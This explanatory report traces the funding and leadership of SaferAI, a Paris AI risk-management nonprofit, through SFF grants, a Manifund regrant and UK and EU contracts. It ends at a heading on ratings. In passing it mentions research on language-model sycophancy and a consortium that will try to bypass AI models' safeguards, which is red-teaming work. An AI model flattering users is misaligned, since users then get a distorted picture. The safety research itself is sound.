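# The funding of SaferAI, a Paris nonprofit for AI risk management

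## What SaferAI is and who runs it

SaferAI is a French nonprofit that tries to bring the risk management of older industries, such as aviation, to the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier AI developers). Siméon Campos founded it, Henry Papadatos now runs it, and donors fund its work. It is based in Paris, with a presence in London and some remote staff elsewhere, according to *SaferAI Research Program Manager Position 2026* (2026), Opportunities for Youth's summary of a SaferAI job advertisement.

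SaferAI's work falls into four streams, according to *Inside SaferAI*, an event notice from the training organisation BlueDot Impact. Researchers build risk models, which estimate how an AI system's abilities could cause real harm through cyberattacks, through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or through loss of human control over the system. A second group studies how developers manage such risks, advises some of them and publishes ratings of their practices. The third stream is drafting technical standards, and the fourth is policy work with the EU, the G7, the OECD and what the notice calls "middle powers".

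SaferAI is very probably an association under the French law of 1901, the usual legal form for a French nonprofit, which has members and a board but no owners. SaferAI's hiring page *Head of Policy*, which seems to date from 2024, calls it a "French organization", and Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) calls it a France-based nonprofit. The Foresight Institute's undated biography *Simeon Campos* also suggests this legal form, because it gives Campos the title of president, which the head of a French association normally holds.

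### Founding and leadership

Sources point to two possible founding years for SaferAI, 2022 and 2023. The *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic body, in a round held in the second half of 2022. It names SaferAI as its own recipient, while several other projects on the list were to receive their money through a host charity. On Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants, the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave dates SaferAI's start to 2023.

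Both sources can be right, since a founder can apply for a grant with a name and a plan. The fund also warned that some payments might fall through and that it might add entries to the list later. The entry is good evidence that Campos had a project called SaferAI in 2022, but weaker evidence that a registered body existed by the end of that year. The project most likely took shape in 2022 and began regular work in 2023. Neither source gives a registration date.

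In 2021, before SaferAI, Campos spent a year on a startup that worked with large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, according to the Foresight Institute. He then co-founded EffiSciences, a French nonprofit that encourages scientists to work on what it regards as the century's most pressing problems. It was founded in January 2022 and had about 20 volunteers and four employees working on AI safety, biological risks and climate change, according to *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit* by Dana, Ségerie and Berthet. Its best-known programme was ML4Good, a ten-day bootcamp that taught some 16 to 20 trainees at a time the basics of machine learning and AI safety, at a cost of about €900 each. By Dana, Ségerie and Berthet's own count, the AI safety unit reached 700 students in a year, 30 of whom were already turning their careers towards the field.

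Campos was already part of the AI safety community when he started SaferAI, and that community has its own grantmakers, who were used to backing young founders with short track records. SaferAI's leaders told Manifund that its funders came from "the wider AI safety space" but that they could not name all of them publicly. Campos drew no salary from SaferAI in its first years and lived on other grants.

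Siméon Campos no longer runs SaferAI. The Singapore Conference on AI still listed him as executive director in April 2025 (SCAI, *Siméon CAMPOS*, 2025), but a profile on the OECD's AI policy site that appears to be later, *Siméon Campos*, lists him as founder and board member. On the forum LessWrong, where he posts as simeon_c, he says he is now building "symbolic world-models", roughly explicit models of how the world behaves that could help keep an AI system safe while it runs, and lists SaferAI among his previous creations. He has stayed somewhat involved in its research and co-authored a SaferAI paper from December 2025.

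Papadatos became executive director in November 2025, according to *Henry Papadatos*, a career profile compiled by the recruitment site Stackforce. Other sources are consistent with a handover that autumn, but only the profile gives the month. The magazine AI Frontiers listed him as managing director when it published an article of his in July 2025, and a later notice from BlueDot Impact lists him as executive director. In between, SaferAI was looking for a second senior manager, and its advertisement *Chief Operating Officer* had a deadline of 31 October 2025.

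According to the same Stackforce chronology, he had joined as a researcher in May 2024 and became managing director that September. Before that he did a master's degree in robotics and data science at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, and spent some months at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. There he worked on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear.

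The other senior staff mostly made their careers outside AI:

- Malcolm Murray, head of research, was a managing vice president at the advisory firm Gartner, where he led research on enterprise risk management and internal audit, according to TRENDS Group's *Malcolm Murray*.
- Chloé Touzet, head of policy, holds an Oxford doctorate in social policy and worked as a policy researcher at the OECD, as her profile there, *Chloé Touzet*, records.
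- James Gealy, who leads the standards work, was an engineer in the aviation industry.
- Gábor Szórád, whom Manifund lists as head of product in about early 2025, is an entrepreneur and former manager of very large teams.

Cornelia Kutterer, once Microsoft's senior director of EU government affairs, has advised the group.

At least nine people besides Campos have held a post at SaferAI or published under its name since the start of 2025. They are Papadatos, the four just listed, the research scientist Jakub Kryś, and three others who co-wrote the December 2025 paper, Lily Stelling, Bruno Galizzi and Max Schaffelder. Some of them may have left since, and support staff rarely appear on papers, so nine is only a rough guide to the organisation's size. SaferAI was still growing in 2026. In June it was hiring its first research program manager, who was to set up a performance-review system for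 the whole staff and work with a chief operating officer, a post it had been trying to fill the previous autumn.

### Risk management, and the case for applying it to AI

In the industries that have practised risk management longest, engineers routinely list what could go wrong and estimate how likely each hazard is and how much damage it would do. Someone with authority sets a tolerable level of risk, the engineers reduce any risk above it, and named people are responsible for each step.

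For example, European and American certification rules for large passenger aircraft sort failures by their consequences. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean less than about one in a billion per hour of flight. Suppose that losing all hydraulic power would destroy the aircraft, and that one hydraulic circuit fails once in 100,000 hours. A single circuit is then far too risky. With two independent circuits, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in ten billion, which is within the limit. The multiplication holds only if the circuits are independent. If both pipes run through the same part of the tail, one explosion can cut them together, so engineers also have to look for shared causes. The manufacturer must demonstrate all this to the regulator before the aircraft carries passengers.

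Frontier AI developers have written documents with a similar purpose. After an intergovernmental summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published "frontier safety frameworks", which describe how they intend to handle catastrophic risks from their models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) sort the contents of these frameworks under four headings taken from established practice: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. SaferAI complains that the companies largely developed their methods from scratch. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post presenting the group's ratings, points out that several industries have refined the risk management literature for decades, and that the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not explicitly refer to it.

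In forum comments posted as simeon_c, Campos argues that the AI safety community uses "risk threshold" for two things that other industries keep separate. One is risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation will accept, which it can set before running any test. The one-in-a-billion rule for aircraft is an example. The other is a key risk indicator, a measurement used as a proxy for the risk. A developer that promises extra safeguards once a model passes a certain score on a test of biological knowledge has chosen an indicator, but has not said how many deaths, at what probability, it considers acceptable. Campos believes that this confusion has hidden unreasonable choices.

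He argues that once a test score is only one indicator among others, a company could tie its safeguards to something it observes while a model is in use. His example is a requirement that fewer than five would-be bioterrorists a year get past the model's protections. He also argues that a company could do most of its risk modelling before it trains a model, because the tests should follow from an account of how harm might occur.

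Campos partly concedes a weakness in this argument. He knew of no specific case in which these concepts had prevented such a confusion in another industry, but he takes their use in nearly all industries as evidence that they are general. That reasonably supports using the vocabulary for AI, though likelihoods are harder to estimate for AI than for aircraft. Aircraft engineers have long records of how often parts fail, whereas nobody has a comparable record for a new AI model, and some of the worst outcomes depend on people deliberately trying to cause them. Estimates for AI must therefore rely much more on expert judgement. SaferAI's founder and staff have nonetheless held to the general idea since at least July 2023, when Campos published an article on basic safety requirements for AI risk management on the OECD's site.

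### The Code of Practice and the standards bodies

Much of SaferAI's policy work concerns two European rule-making processes. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign it must demonstrate compliance in some other way. Before the drafting began, SaferAI held a workshop in Brussels with Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, as part of a campaign to include civil society in the process. Papadatos later sat on one of the expert working groups.

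SaferAI's founder, Campos, and his successor, Papadatos, judge the Code somewhat differently. Papadatos presented it in AI Frontiers, two days after its publication, as a strong incentive for developers to adopt measurably safer practices. Campos, writing as simeon_c, has called it flawed because he thinks developers' muddled notion of thresholds had by then become the standard and policymakers could no longer undo it.

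CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, have a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which writes the technical specifications that turn the AI Act's general requirements into things an engineer can check. When the Commission accepts such a standard and cites it in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. ISO and IEC write international standards, which don't have this tie to EU law. Gealy co-leads the European project on AI risk management and edits an ISO/IEC document on benchmarking and red-teaming language models (testing them by attacking them), according to AI Standards Hub's page *James Gealy*. This is an unusually direct route to influence for a group of SaferAI's size, since the people who draft these standards shape texts that large companies will later have to follow.

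### Why it needs donors, and who they might be

Little of this work has an obvious buyer. Employers generally pay for the time their experts spend on standards committees, which is easy for a large technology company and hard for a small nonprofit. Policymakers do not pay for advice they did not commission. SaferAI could in principle charge for ratings, but a rating loses much of its value if the rated company has paid for it. Payment would raise the same concern about SaferAI's advice to AI companies. BlueDot Impact mentions this advice but not its terms, so it is unclear whether any company pays for it.

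SaferAI's job posting *Chief Operating Officer* listed fundraising first among the duties. The new manager would maintain relations with grantmakers and donors, write proposals and budgets, and forecast how long the organisation's money would last. SaferAI offered its head of policy a salary of €50,000 to €65,000 a year, on top of which a French employer must pay substantial social contributions.

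A few grantmakers matter for tracing this money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs rounds in which several evaluators assess applications, and it publishes the resulting grants as recommendations. Most of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Tallinn was also the main funder of Lightspeed Grants, a 2023 programme that promised applicants quick decisions, so grants from both SFF and Lightspeed would come mostly from him. Manifund lets donors fund projects directly and gives some individuals, called regrantors, a budget to award as they choose; Gleave was one of them. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, so it is an obvious place to look for a grant to SaferAI.

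## Grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published tables

SFF has published tables for five general grant rounds since the second half of 2022. SaferAI, or a project of Campos's with almost the same name, appears in four of them, with entries totaling $945,800. These are all amounts that evaluators recommended Jaan Tallinn give, and the tables only occasionally show that he gave them. Tallinn is also an investor in Anthropic, one of the companies SaferAI rates.

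### How the S-Process works

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), Tallinn created SFF largely so that other people would decide where his donations went. Tallinn could then credibly tell anyone he met that there was no point in pitching to him. Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, has served as an SFF evaluator three times.

SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". SFF's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) sets out the steps:

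1. Each evaluator, or Recommender, states how much good each extra dollar would do for each applicant. That value normally falls as the applicant gets more money.
2. Tallinn does the same for the Recommenders, stating how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
3. An algorithm lets the Recommenders take turns. At each turn, one of them gives money to the applicant for whom, by that Recommender's own figures, the next dollar is worth most.
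4. The Recommenders discuss the result and revise their figures until the end of the last meeting. Tallinn can then adjust the final amounts.

This favours applicants that at least one Recommender values highly. Suppose three Recommenders can each direct $100,000, and a laboratory and a think tank have applied. One Recommender values a dollar to the laboratory at 10, and the other two value it at 0. All three value a dollar to the think tank at 4. If their valuations were averaged, the think tank would score 4 and the laboratory 3.3, so the think tank would get all $300,000, provided its extra dollars kept that value. Under the S-Process, the first Recommender gives $100,000 to the laboratory, and the other two give a total of $200,000 to the think tank.

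Since 2024 SFF has used twelve Recommenders, divided into three tracks. Six are on the Main Track. Three are on the Freedom Track and look for ways to stop AI from concentrating authority, and three are on the Fairness Track and look for ways AI could help people with little power. Each track can fund any eligible applicant. SFF also added a simulated "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which directs money according to the average of the Recommenders' figures and so gives some weight to applicants that many of them like moderately.

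Recommenders have to skim every eligible application but need not evaluate each one fully, so the process is not a detailed audit of the applicants. Mowshowitz spent far more than the required hours in 2024 and 2025 and still could not seriously investigate all the promising applications.

### Speculation Grants and Matching Pledges

A grant round takes six to eight months, so SFF also makes Speculation Grants, which can come through within weeks. In early 2025, about 40 people called Speculators had budgets averaging around $500,000 each to make these grants, according to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. An applicant normally needs a Speculation Grant to be sure of a place in the round.

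SFF then deducts the Speculation Grant from the amount recommended in the round and recommends paying the difference. If the grant is larger than the recommendation, the applicant keeps the grant and receives nothing more. In 2025, for example, the Secure AI Project had a Speculation Grant of $520,000 and a recommendation of $383,000, so it was to keep the $520,000 with no further payment. SFF also raises or cuts each Speculator's budget according to how highly their grants are valued in the round, which gives Speculators a reason to back applicants they expect the Recommenders to like.

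Under a Matching Pledge, new in 2025, Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises outside donations by a deadline. The applicant chooses the deadline and the matching rate, from 25 cents to $4 per outside dollar. Applicants who ask for a pledge also do better in the S-Process, according to SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*. The algorithm estimates how much good the outside donations would do and scales up the Recommenders' figures for that applicant accordingly.

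### The entries

| Round | Recommended | Origin of the recommendation | Speculation Grant (included) | Matching Pledge (included) | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, second half | $214,000 | No breakdown | None listed | Did not exist | 2.1% of $10 million |
| 2023, first half | None | – | – | – | 0% of $21 million |
| 2023, second half | $325,800, to "Campos Safer AI Project" | Lightspeed Grants: $144,800 in a first tranche, $181,000 in a second | None listed | Did not exist | 1.7% of $18.78 million |
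| 2024 | $95,000 | Main Track $23,000; Synthetic Mean Recommender $72,000 | $25,000 | Did not exist | 0.5% of $19.01 million |
| 2025 | $311,000 | Freedom Track $307,000; Fairness Track $4,000 | $90,000 | $111,000 | 0.9% of $34.33 million |
| **Total** | **$945,800** | | **$115,000** | **$111,000** | |

The round totals for 2022 and early 2023 come from SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and the total for late 2023 includes Lightspeed's recommendations. The entries come to $834,800 without the Matching Pledge, $620,000 without Lightspeed, and $509,000 without either. The last figure is the amount SFF recommended for SaferAI in its own rounds with no condition about outside donors.

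SaferAI's share was largest in the first of these rounds and then fell, partly because the rounds grew. The 2025 round was more than three times the size of the one in late 2022. The 2024 grant of $95,000 was small for an organisation with staff. It would have been roughly enough to employ a head of policy for a year, including employer contributions.

The three entries in SaferAI's own name are for general support, meaning it could spend the money on any of its work. They therefore don't show how much went to ratings, standards or policy.

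SFF lists only the applicants it recommends, so the gap in early 2023 may mean that SaferAI applied without being recommended or that it did not apply.

### The Lightspeed entry

The largest of the four entries, $325,800 for the "Campos Safer AI Project" in late 2023, is also the least certain to have gone to SaferAI. It comes from Lightspeed, which had its own evaluators and whose results SFF included in the same table at Tallinn's request. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists no receiving charity or purpose for the entry, and Lightspeed was to announce both later.

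Several things suggest that the money went to Campos personally. The entry uses his surname, like dozens of others that look like grants to individuals, such as "Pope Alignment Research" or "Farnik Interpretability". EffiSciences, Campos's earlier nonprofit, is listed in the same table as its own receiving charity. SFF had listed SaferAI the same way a year earlier, so its omission from this entry is a little odd if the grant was meant for the organisation. In those years Campos lived on grants, not on a salary from SaferAI.

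The evidence is not conclusive, since two organisations, PauseAI and Arb Research, also appear without a receiving charity. The sum is also more than one person would need to live in Paris for a year or two, so at least part of it was probably for staff or other project costs. The grant most likely paid for SaferAI's work in a broad sense, whoever received it, but a strict count of grants to the organisation should still exclude it.

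SFF's own Recommenders gave the project nothing in that round, but they did not necessarily reject it. Lightspeed decided its amounts first, and SFF took them into account to avoid overfunding people who had applied to both.

### The 2025 entry in detail

The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $311,000 for SaferAI, which breaks down as follows:

- $90,000 was a Speculation Grant, awarded before the round ended.
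- $110,000 was an ordinary grant, to be paid after the round.
- $111,000 was a Matching Pledge at a rate of one to one, with a deadline of 31 December 2025.

SaferAI was thus due $200,000 whether or not it raised anything else. If it raised $111,000 from outside donors in time, it would get the whole pledge and have $422,000 in all.

An applicant names a baseline that it wants as an ordinary grant, and any recommendation above the baseline becomes a Matching Pledge, up to a maximum that also depends on the application. SaferAI's recommendation consists of a $200,000 ordinary grant and a $111,000 pledge. Since only the first amount is a round number, SaferAI probably set its baseline at $200,000 and hoped to have more than $111,000 matched, but the recommendation fell short of the maximum.

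The match may have been difficult to complete. Only donations received after SFF announced the pledges counted, and SFF expected to announce them by the end of September, about three months before the deadline. Just four of the 29 organisations with pledges had chosen this deadline, which was the earliest. Campos also handed SaferAI over to Papadatos that autumn.

Donations from Tallinn, or from bodies he funds, did not count either. This may have excluded some of the most likely donors, since SFF's tables list AI safety grantmakers such as the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund as recipients of Tallinn's money. However, SaferAI did not have to raise the full amount, because SFF's rules allow partial matches as long as at least $10,000 in matching money is due for a quarter.

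SFF published its table before the deadline, so the table cannot show how much SaferAI raised. The $111,000 is therefore only a pledge, and all, some or none of it may have been paid.

### How much Tallinn actually paid

SFF warns that any recommended grant could still fall through. Matching Pledges are not legally binding and need Tallinn's final approval. He can also give money that the S-Process did not recommend, so his actual support could be higher or lower than the tables show.

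The Speculation Grants are the best-documented payments. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) divides the recommended money into $3.99 million already distributed through Speculation Grants and $15.02 million still to be distributed. SaferAI's $25,000 is part of the $3.99 million, so it had been paid. The $90,000 in 2025 had very likely been paid too, since SFF counted $6.15 million of that round's Speculation Grants as already distributed and only about $50,000 as pending, apart from some tied to Matching Pledges. The two grants total $115,000, or 12% of the $945,800.

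The evidence that SaferAI received the $214,000 from 2022 is weaker. SFF later described the round's $10 million as "distributed", but it did so when announcing that the recommendations were final, so it may not have meant that every payment had gone out. The later recommendations are also mild evidence that this money arrived, because if SFF had been unable to pay SaferAI in 2022 or 2023, it would have known this when it considered SaferAI again in 2024. SaferAI has probably received most of the $509,000, but the tables do not prove it.

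### Who wanted to fund SaferAI

In 2024, three quarters of SaferAI's recommended funding came from the Synthetic Mean Recommender and none from the Freedom Track. This would be expected if several evaluators thought moderately well of SaferAI but few ranked it near the top. In 2025, almost all the recommended funding came from the Freedom Track, so at least one of that track's three Recommenders must have been keen on SaferAI. None came from the Main Track or the Synthetic Mean Recommender. The other evaluators didn't necessarily dislike SaferAI, because under the S-Process an extra dollar to an applicant is worth less once someone else has funded it.

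One reason for the change may be that the Freedom Track had more money. It recommended $13.99 million in 2025, up from $3.29 million the year before, so it could fund applicants further down its list. SaferAI's request for a Matching Pledge would also have raised its score. If all the outside money arrived and every dollar did equal good, $311,000 from Tallinn would bring $422,000 of benefit, and the algorithm would multiply the Recommenders' figures by about 1.36. The real multiplier was probably smaller, because the algorithm accounts for the chance that matches fall short.

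The Freedom Track may also have favored work on European rule-making. It supplied all of the $336,000 recommended for The Future Society and $197,000 of the $328,000 recommended for AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research. Mowshowitz credits both groups with work on the EU's Code of Practice, which he thinks was otherwise remarkably neglected.

Mowshowitz, a Freedom Track Recommender in both years, writes that he has been impressed by Campos and his track record, including at SaferAI. He rates SaferAI's funding need "medium", meaning that between about $250,000 and $2 million could fully fund it. His confidence rating for it is only "low", while The Future Society and AI Standards Lab both get "high". He still means a low rating as praise, since he leaves most organisations off his list. He says Campos decided to step down after the SFF round, and he advises anyone considering a substantial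 donation to assess SaferAI afresh.

SFF publishes totals for each track, not for each person, so its tables don't show who was behind the $307,000. It could have been any of the three Freedom Track Recommenders in 2025, who were Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and someone who chose to remain anonymous. Mowshowitz's praise for Campos is consistent with his having backed the grant, and his doubts concern something that happened after the round. But he was also on the track in 2024, when it gave SaferAI nothing.

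### What a larger budget would have changed

After each of these two rounds, SFF also estimated what the Recommenders would have done with more money, hoping that other donors would contribute. These estimates are simulations, and no money was promised.

SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) indicates that SaferAI would have received another $60,000 if SFF's budget for the round had been $10 million larger. An extra $5 million would have produced no further recommendation for SaferAI large enough for SFF to publish. For 2025, SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists another $70,000 for SaferAI if the budget had been $5 million larger, or $240,000 if it had been $15 million larger, which would have brought SaferAI's total for the year to $551,000.

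In 2025, SaferAI would have received 1.6% of the extra $15 million, compared with 0.9% of the actual round. The Recommenders evidently thought it could use much more than they gave it. In 2024 the difference was slight, at 0.6% compared with 0.5%.

In the 2024 simulation, SFF published a further recommendation only if it was at least $100,000 or at least 10% of the applicant's basic request. SaferAI's further recommendation of $60,000 must have met the 10% test, so its basic request was roughly $600,000 or less. The $95,000 recommended for SaferAI was therefore at least about a sixth of that request.

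### The 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million across its 2026 rounds. Applications for the main round closed on 22 April, and SFF expected to announce the results in September and pay the grants before the end of the year. Web and news searches found no 2026 table, though SFF may have published one that search engines had not yet indexed. It is therefore unclear whether SaferAI applied, and whether Tallinn's support has continued since Campos left.

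## The Manifund grant, and what other funders' records show

Adam Gleave gave SaferAI a grant, probably of $100,000, through Manifund in early 2025. It is the best-documented donation SaferAI has received outside SFF's rounds. Gleave published his reasons for making it, while SFF's tables do not give reasons for its grants. SaferAI has since won a British government contract worth about £64,000 and joined a consortium that works for the European Commission. It also has donors it cannot name publicly. Searches turned up no grant from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

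### How regranting works

Regrantors choose projects on their own. Manifund reviews each grant before releasing the money and can veto it for any reason, though it defers strongly to the regrantor's judgement. It publishes the names of the regrantor and the recipient, the amount and the regrantor's reasons.

Many regrantors do this part-time, alongside jobs in AI safety. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that their first $100,000 of grants will often do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because they notice opportunities in their own field that a professional would miss. But a busy person may not search very widely. Gleave wrote that he had not searched extensively for similar projects and did not claim that SaferAI was the best use of the money, only that it cleared the general bar for funding work on technical AI governance.

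Most regrants are small. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 of them, totaling $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000 each. Only four of the 146 grants made between April 2025 and June 2026 were for $100,000 or more. None of the 146 went to SaferAI.

### The size and date of the grant

A secondary database of grants lists the amount as $100,000 and the date as February 2025. Gleave's own figures fit this. He wrote that he had around $125,000 left and was giving SaferAI most of it, about a quarter of his total Manifund budget. Manifund had originally given him $400,000, a quarter of which is $100,000. In late 2024 his Manifund account held $122,898, after seven grants totaling $137,632, so a $100,000 grant would be 81% of his remaining balance.

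"Total budget" could also mean the $260,530 available to Gleave after he returned $364,470 to Manifund and later received another $225,000. A quarter of that is about $65,000, which would be only just over half of his balance, so $100,000 fits better.

The date is also plausible. The grant must have come after late 2024, when it was not yet in Gleave's account history, and before April 2025, when Manifund's list of later grants begins. The grant's page now has a closing report, so SaferAI almost certainly received the money. If the amount was $100,000, it was twice his largest earlier grant, $50,000 to the research group Timaeus.

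### Gleave's reasons and doubts

Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical AI safety research. From 2020 to 2022 he was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, another grantmaker in the field.

Gleave wrote on Manifund that SaferAI had quickly become a reputable and informed source on AI risk management and standards, and he liked its team's varied experience and its contacts among policymakers. By then SaferAI was involved in the Code of Practice, in a consortium run by the US standards agency NIST, and in an OECD taskforce on the G7's Hiroshima Process for AI. These are reasons to think SaferAI was well placed to have an effect. Gleave did not name a standard or company policy that it had already changed, though that would have been a lot to expect of such a young organisation.

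His main doubt was about management. SaferAI was growing fast under inexperienced leaders, and it was working at once on standards, ratings and policy advice, which complement each other but need coordinating. Many of the staff, including Campos, were junior, and most of the senior people came from neighbouring fields. The team had the necessary skills between them, but combining those skills would also take a lot of coordination. SaferAI intended to try a more focused approach over the following six months.

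Later events suggest Gleave was right to worry about this. In autumn 2025 SaferAI was looking for a chief operating officer, so it evidently wanted more management capacity. BlueDot Impact's later notice still lists four streams of work, so SaferAI does not seem to have narrowed its focus much. Papadatos, who replaced Campos, had joined as a researcher only in 2024.

The write-up also warns that AI companies lobby hard against safety standards proposed by civil society. Many of SaferAI's initiatives could fail even if it did its work well. This is a good reason for donors not to expect too much, but only a weak reason to prefer another group, since every group in this field has the same problem.

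Gleave declared no conflict of interest. He knew Campos best of anyone on the team, and they had only chatted at conferences about twice a year.

### What SaferAI wanted the money for

SaferAI's leaders planned to use their next $300,000 to:

- hire machine-learning researchers to develop risk models with Murray, the head of research;
- put Campos on the payroll;
- give part-time senior staff and advisers more to do;
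- hire a pool of research assistants who could help on various projects.

Gleave wrote that in principle he would have been excited to fund at least this much, a third of which a $100,000 grant would have covered. SaferAI's leaders estimated that they could use more than €2 million in total, about seven times as much. They based this on the range of opportunities they saw, and the write-up includes no breakdown.

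SaferAI looks cheaper to run than it was because Campos had no salary, and the people whose grants he lived on were in effect paying its director. Moving him to the payroll would have used some of the new money without adding staff.

The grant's very short closing report lists "general support and hiring two ML researchers", which matches the first item in the plan. It does not name the researchers, describe their work, or specify whether Campos ever drew a salary.

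### The donors SaferAI does not name

SaferAI told Gleave that it had several institutional and private funders but could not publish a detailed list "for various reasons", though it might be able to give more details in private. SFF and Manifund publish their grants, so the confidentiality presumably concerns other donors. The published grants are therefore probably only part of SaferAI's income, and there is no good way to tell how large a part.

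Donors often have ordinary reasons for staying anonymous, such as avoiding a flood of requests. But SaferAI rates AI companies, so its readers have a legitimate interest in whether any donor owns part of one. Readers can take Tallinn's investment in Anthropic into account because it is public, but they can't do the same for donors they don't know about. This may become more important, since Manifund reports that people generally expect a lot of money from Anthropic and OpenAI to flow into AI safety soon. There is no evidence that a company SaferAI rates, or anyone who works for one, has funded its ratings.

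Web searches found no fuller list of funders published by SaferAI, though it may have added one to its site since the grant. Two public registers could also help identify its funders.

The EU Transparency Register covers organisations that try to influence EU institutions. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), an entry for another AI policy nonprofit, notes that non-commercial organisations have not had to provide a lobbying budget since September 2021. But the register's rules require them to give their total budget and to name any donor who contributes more than €10,000 and more than 10% of that budget. An entry for SaferAI would therefore probably identify its largest donors. Web searches found no such entry, but they can easily miss entries in this kind of database.

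The other is the French government's collection of accounts filed by associations, which anyone can search through Service-Public's *Consult the announcements of associations and foundations*. A web search found no accounts for SaferAI, but it did not cover the service's database. SaferAI may not have to publish any. A French association generally must publish accounts only if it receives more than €153,000 a year in public subsidies, or in donations that earn the donor a French tax reduction. Grants from foreign donors often count as neither.

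### Open Philanthropy and other grantmakers

Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Web searches found no grant from it to SaferAI. They also returned parts of Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a list of grants as of mid-2025, and SaferAI does not appear in those parts. The searches did not cover the rest of the list or Coefficient Giving's own site, so they are only modest evidence that SaferAI received no such grant.

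The list includes a grant of $37,000 to the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, so a small grant to SaferAI could well have been on it. But even a complete search could miss a grant, because a funder may publish it months late, omit it at the recipient's request, or pay it through another organisation. A funder could also have supported Campos personally. Manifund recommends that people make grants unsuited to publication through other funders, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, SFF and Open Philanthropy. It evidently thought that all three could make some grants privately.

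It is also possible that SaferAI never asked Open Philanthropy for money. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, said in 2024 that some think tanks outside the US avoid American money so as not to seem influenced by it. SaferAI works closely with European institutions and might have had the same concern. But Manifund is a US-registered charity, so SaferAI did not refuse all American money. There is no evidence that either SaferAI or Open Philanthropy turned the other down.

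*GiveWell for AI Safety*, a forum post about where individuals could donate, questions the assumption that a rejection by a large funder is a sign of a weak project. It lists SaferAI as one of six organisations actively seeking donations, and its author found SaferAI only because it had sought funds on Manifund. SFF's evaluators recommended SaferAI in three rounds, so the question matters less for SaferAI than for a group that every large funder has passed over.

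No primary source found in these searches confirms a grant to SaferAI from any of five other likely funders:

- the Long-Term Future Fund, where Gleave used to work;
- Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors;
- Founders Pledge, whose members are entrepreneurs who promise to give away part of their proceeds;
- the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and also makes grants;
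- the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools donors' money for AI safety projects.

The searches did not go through these funders' full grant lists, so any of them could be among SaferAI's unnamed donors.

### Public contracts

SaferAI also earns money from governments. On 2 October 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) awarded it a contract worth £63,542.92 before VAT, according to DSIT's *Justification* (2025). SaferAI was to review how the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) assesses risk. The contract's value was about $85,000, nearly as much as SFF's total recommendation for SaferAI in 2024. The notice dates from the day of the award, so it does not show whether DSIT has paid.

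DSIT did not invite competing bids, explaining that competition was absent "for technical reasons", an exemption for services that only one supplier can provide. This may be an overstatement, since other groups also study AI risk management, but the officials evidently thought SaferAI's expertise was hard to replace. SaferAI does not rate AISI, so the contract does not compromise its ratings the way a payment from a developer would. The contract could still make SaferAI more reluctant to criticise AISI in public.

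The second contract is with the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The office chose a consortium led by FAR.AI to spend three years studying how AI could help people produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (FAR.AI, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). SaferAI and SecureBio are the other two members, and three more organisations are subcontractors. SecureBio (2026) also lists SaferAI in the consortium.

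The consortium will hold workshops with the AI Office to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds. It will also develop tests for AI models, try to bypass their safeguards, and brief the Commission on new developments. FAR.AI describes SaferAI's expertise as governance and risk modelling, so SaferAI will probably work mostly on the risk models and thresholds. SaferAI is now being paid to help the AI Office set thresholds, which Campos thinks the Code of Practice got wrong.

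Neither announcement gives SaferAI's share of the money. The whole tender was worth €9 million and had six parts, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025), and this consortium won one of them. If the parts were equal, the consortium's three members and three subcontractors would divide €1.5 million, and SaferAI would most likely get hundreds of thousands of euros over three years. This is only a rough guide, because the parts may well differ in size.

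The contract also makes Gleave's organisation a partner of a group he had funded about a year earlier. The Commission opened the tender in May 2025, after he made the grant, so the partnership does not contradict his statement that he had no conflict of interest at the time.

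## What SaferAI has produced

SaferAI has mainly published ratings of AI companies, a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI, and models that estimate how much AI adds to the damage from cyberattacks. Its staff have also worked on European and international rules, but searches found no provision traceable to them. Anthropic, in which Jaan Tallinn has invested, has come first in every edition of the ratings, but searches found no evidence that his investment or donations affected the scores.

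### How the ratings work

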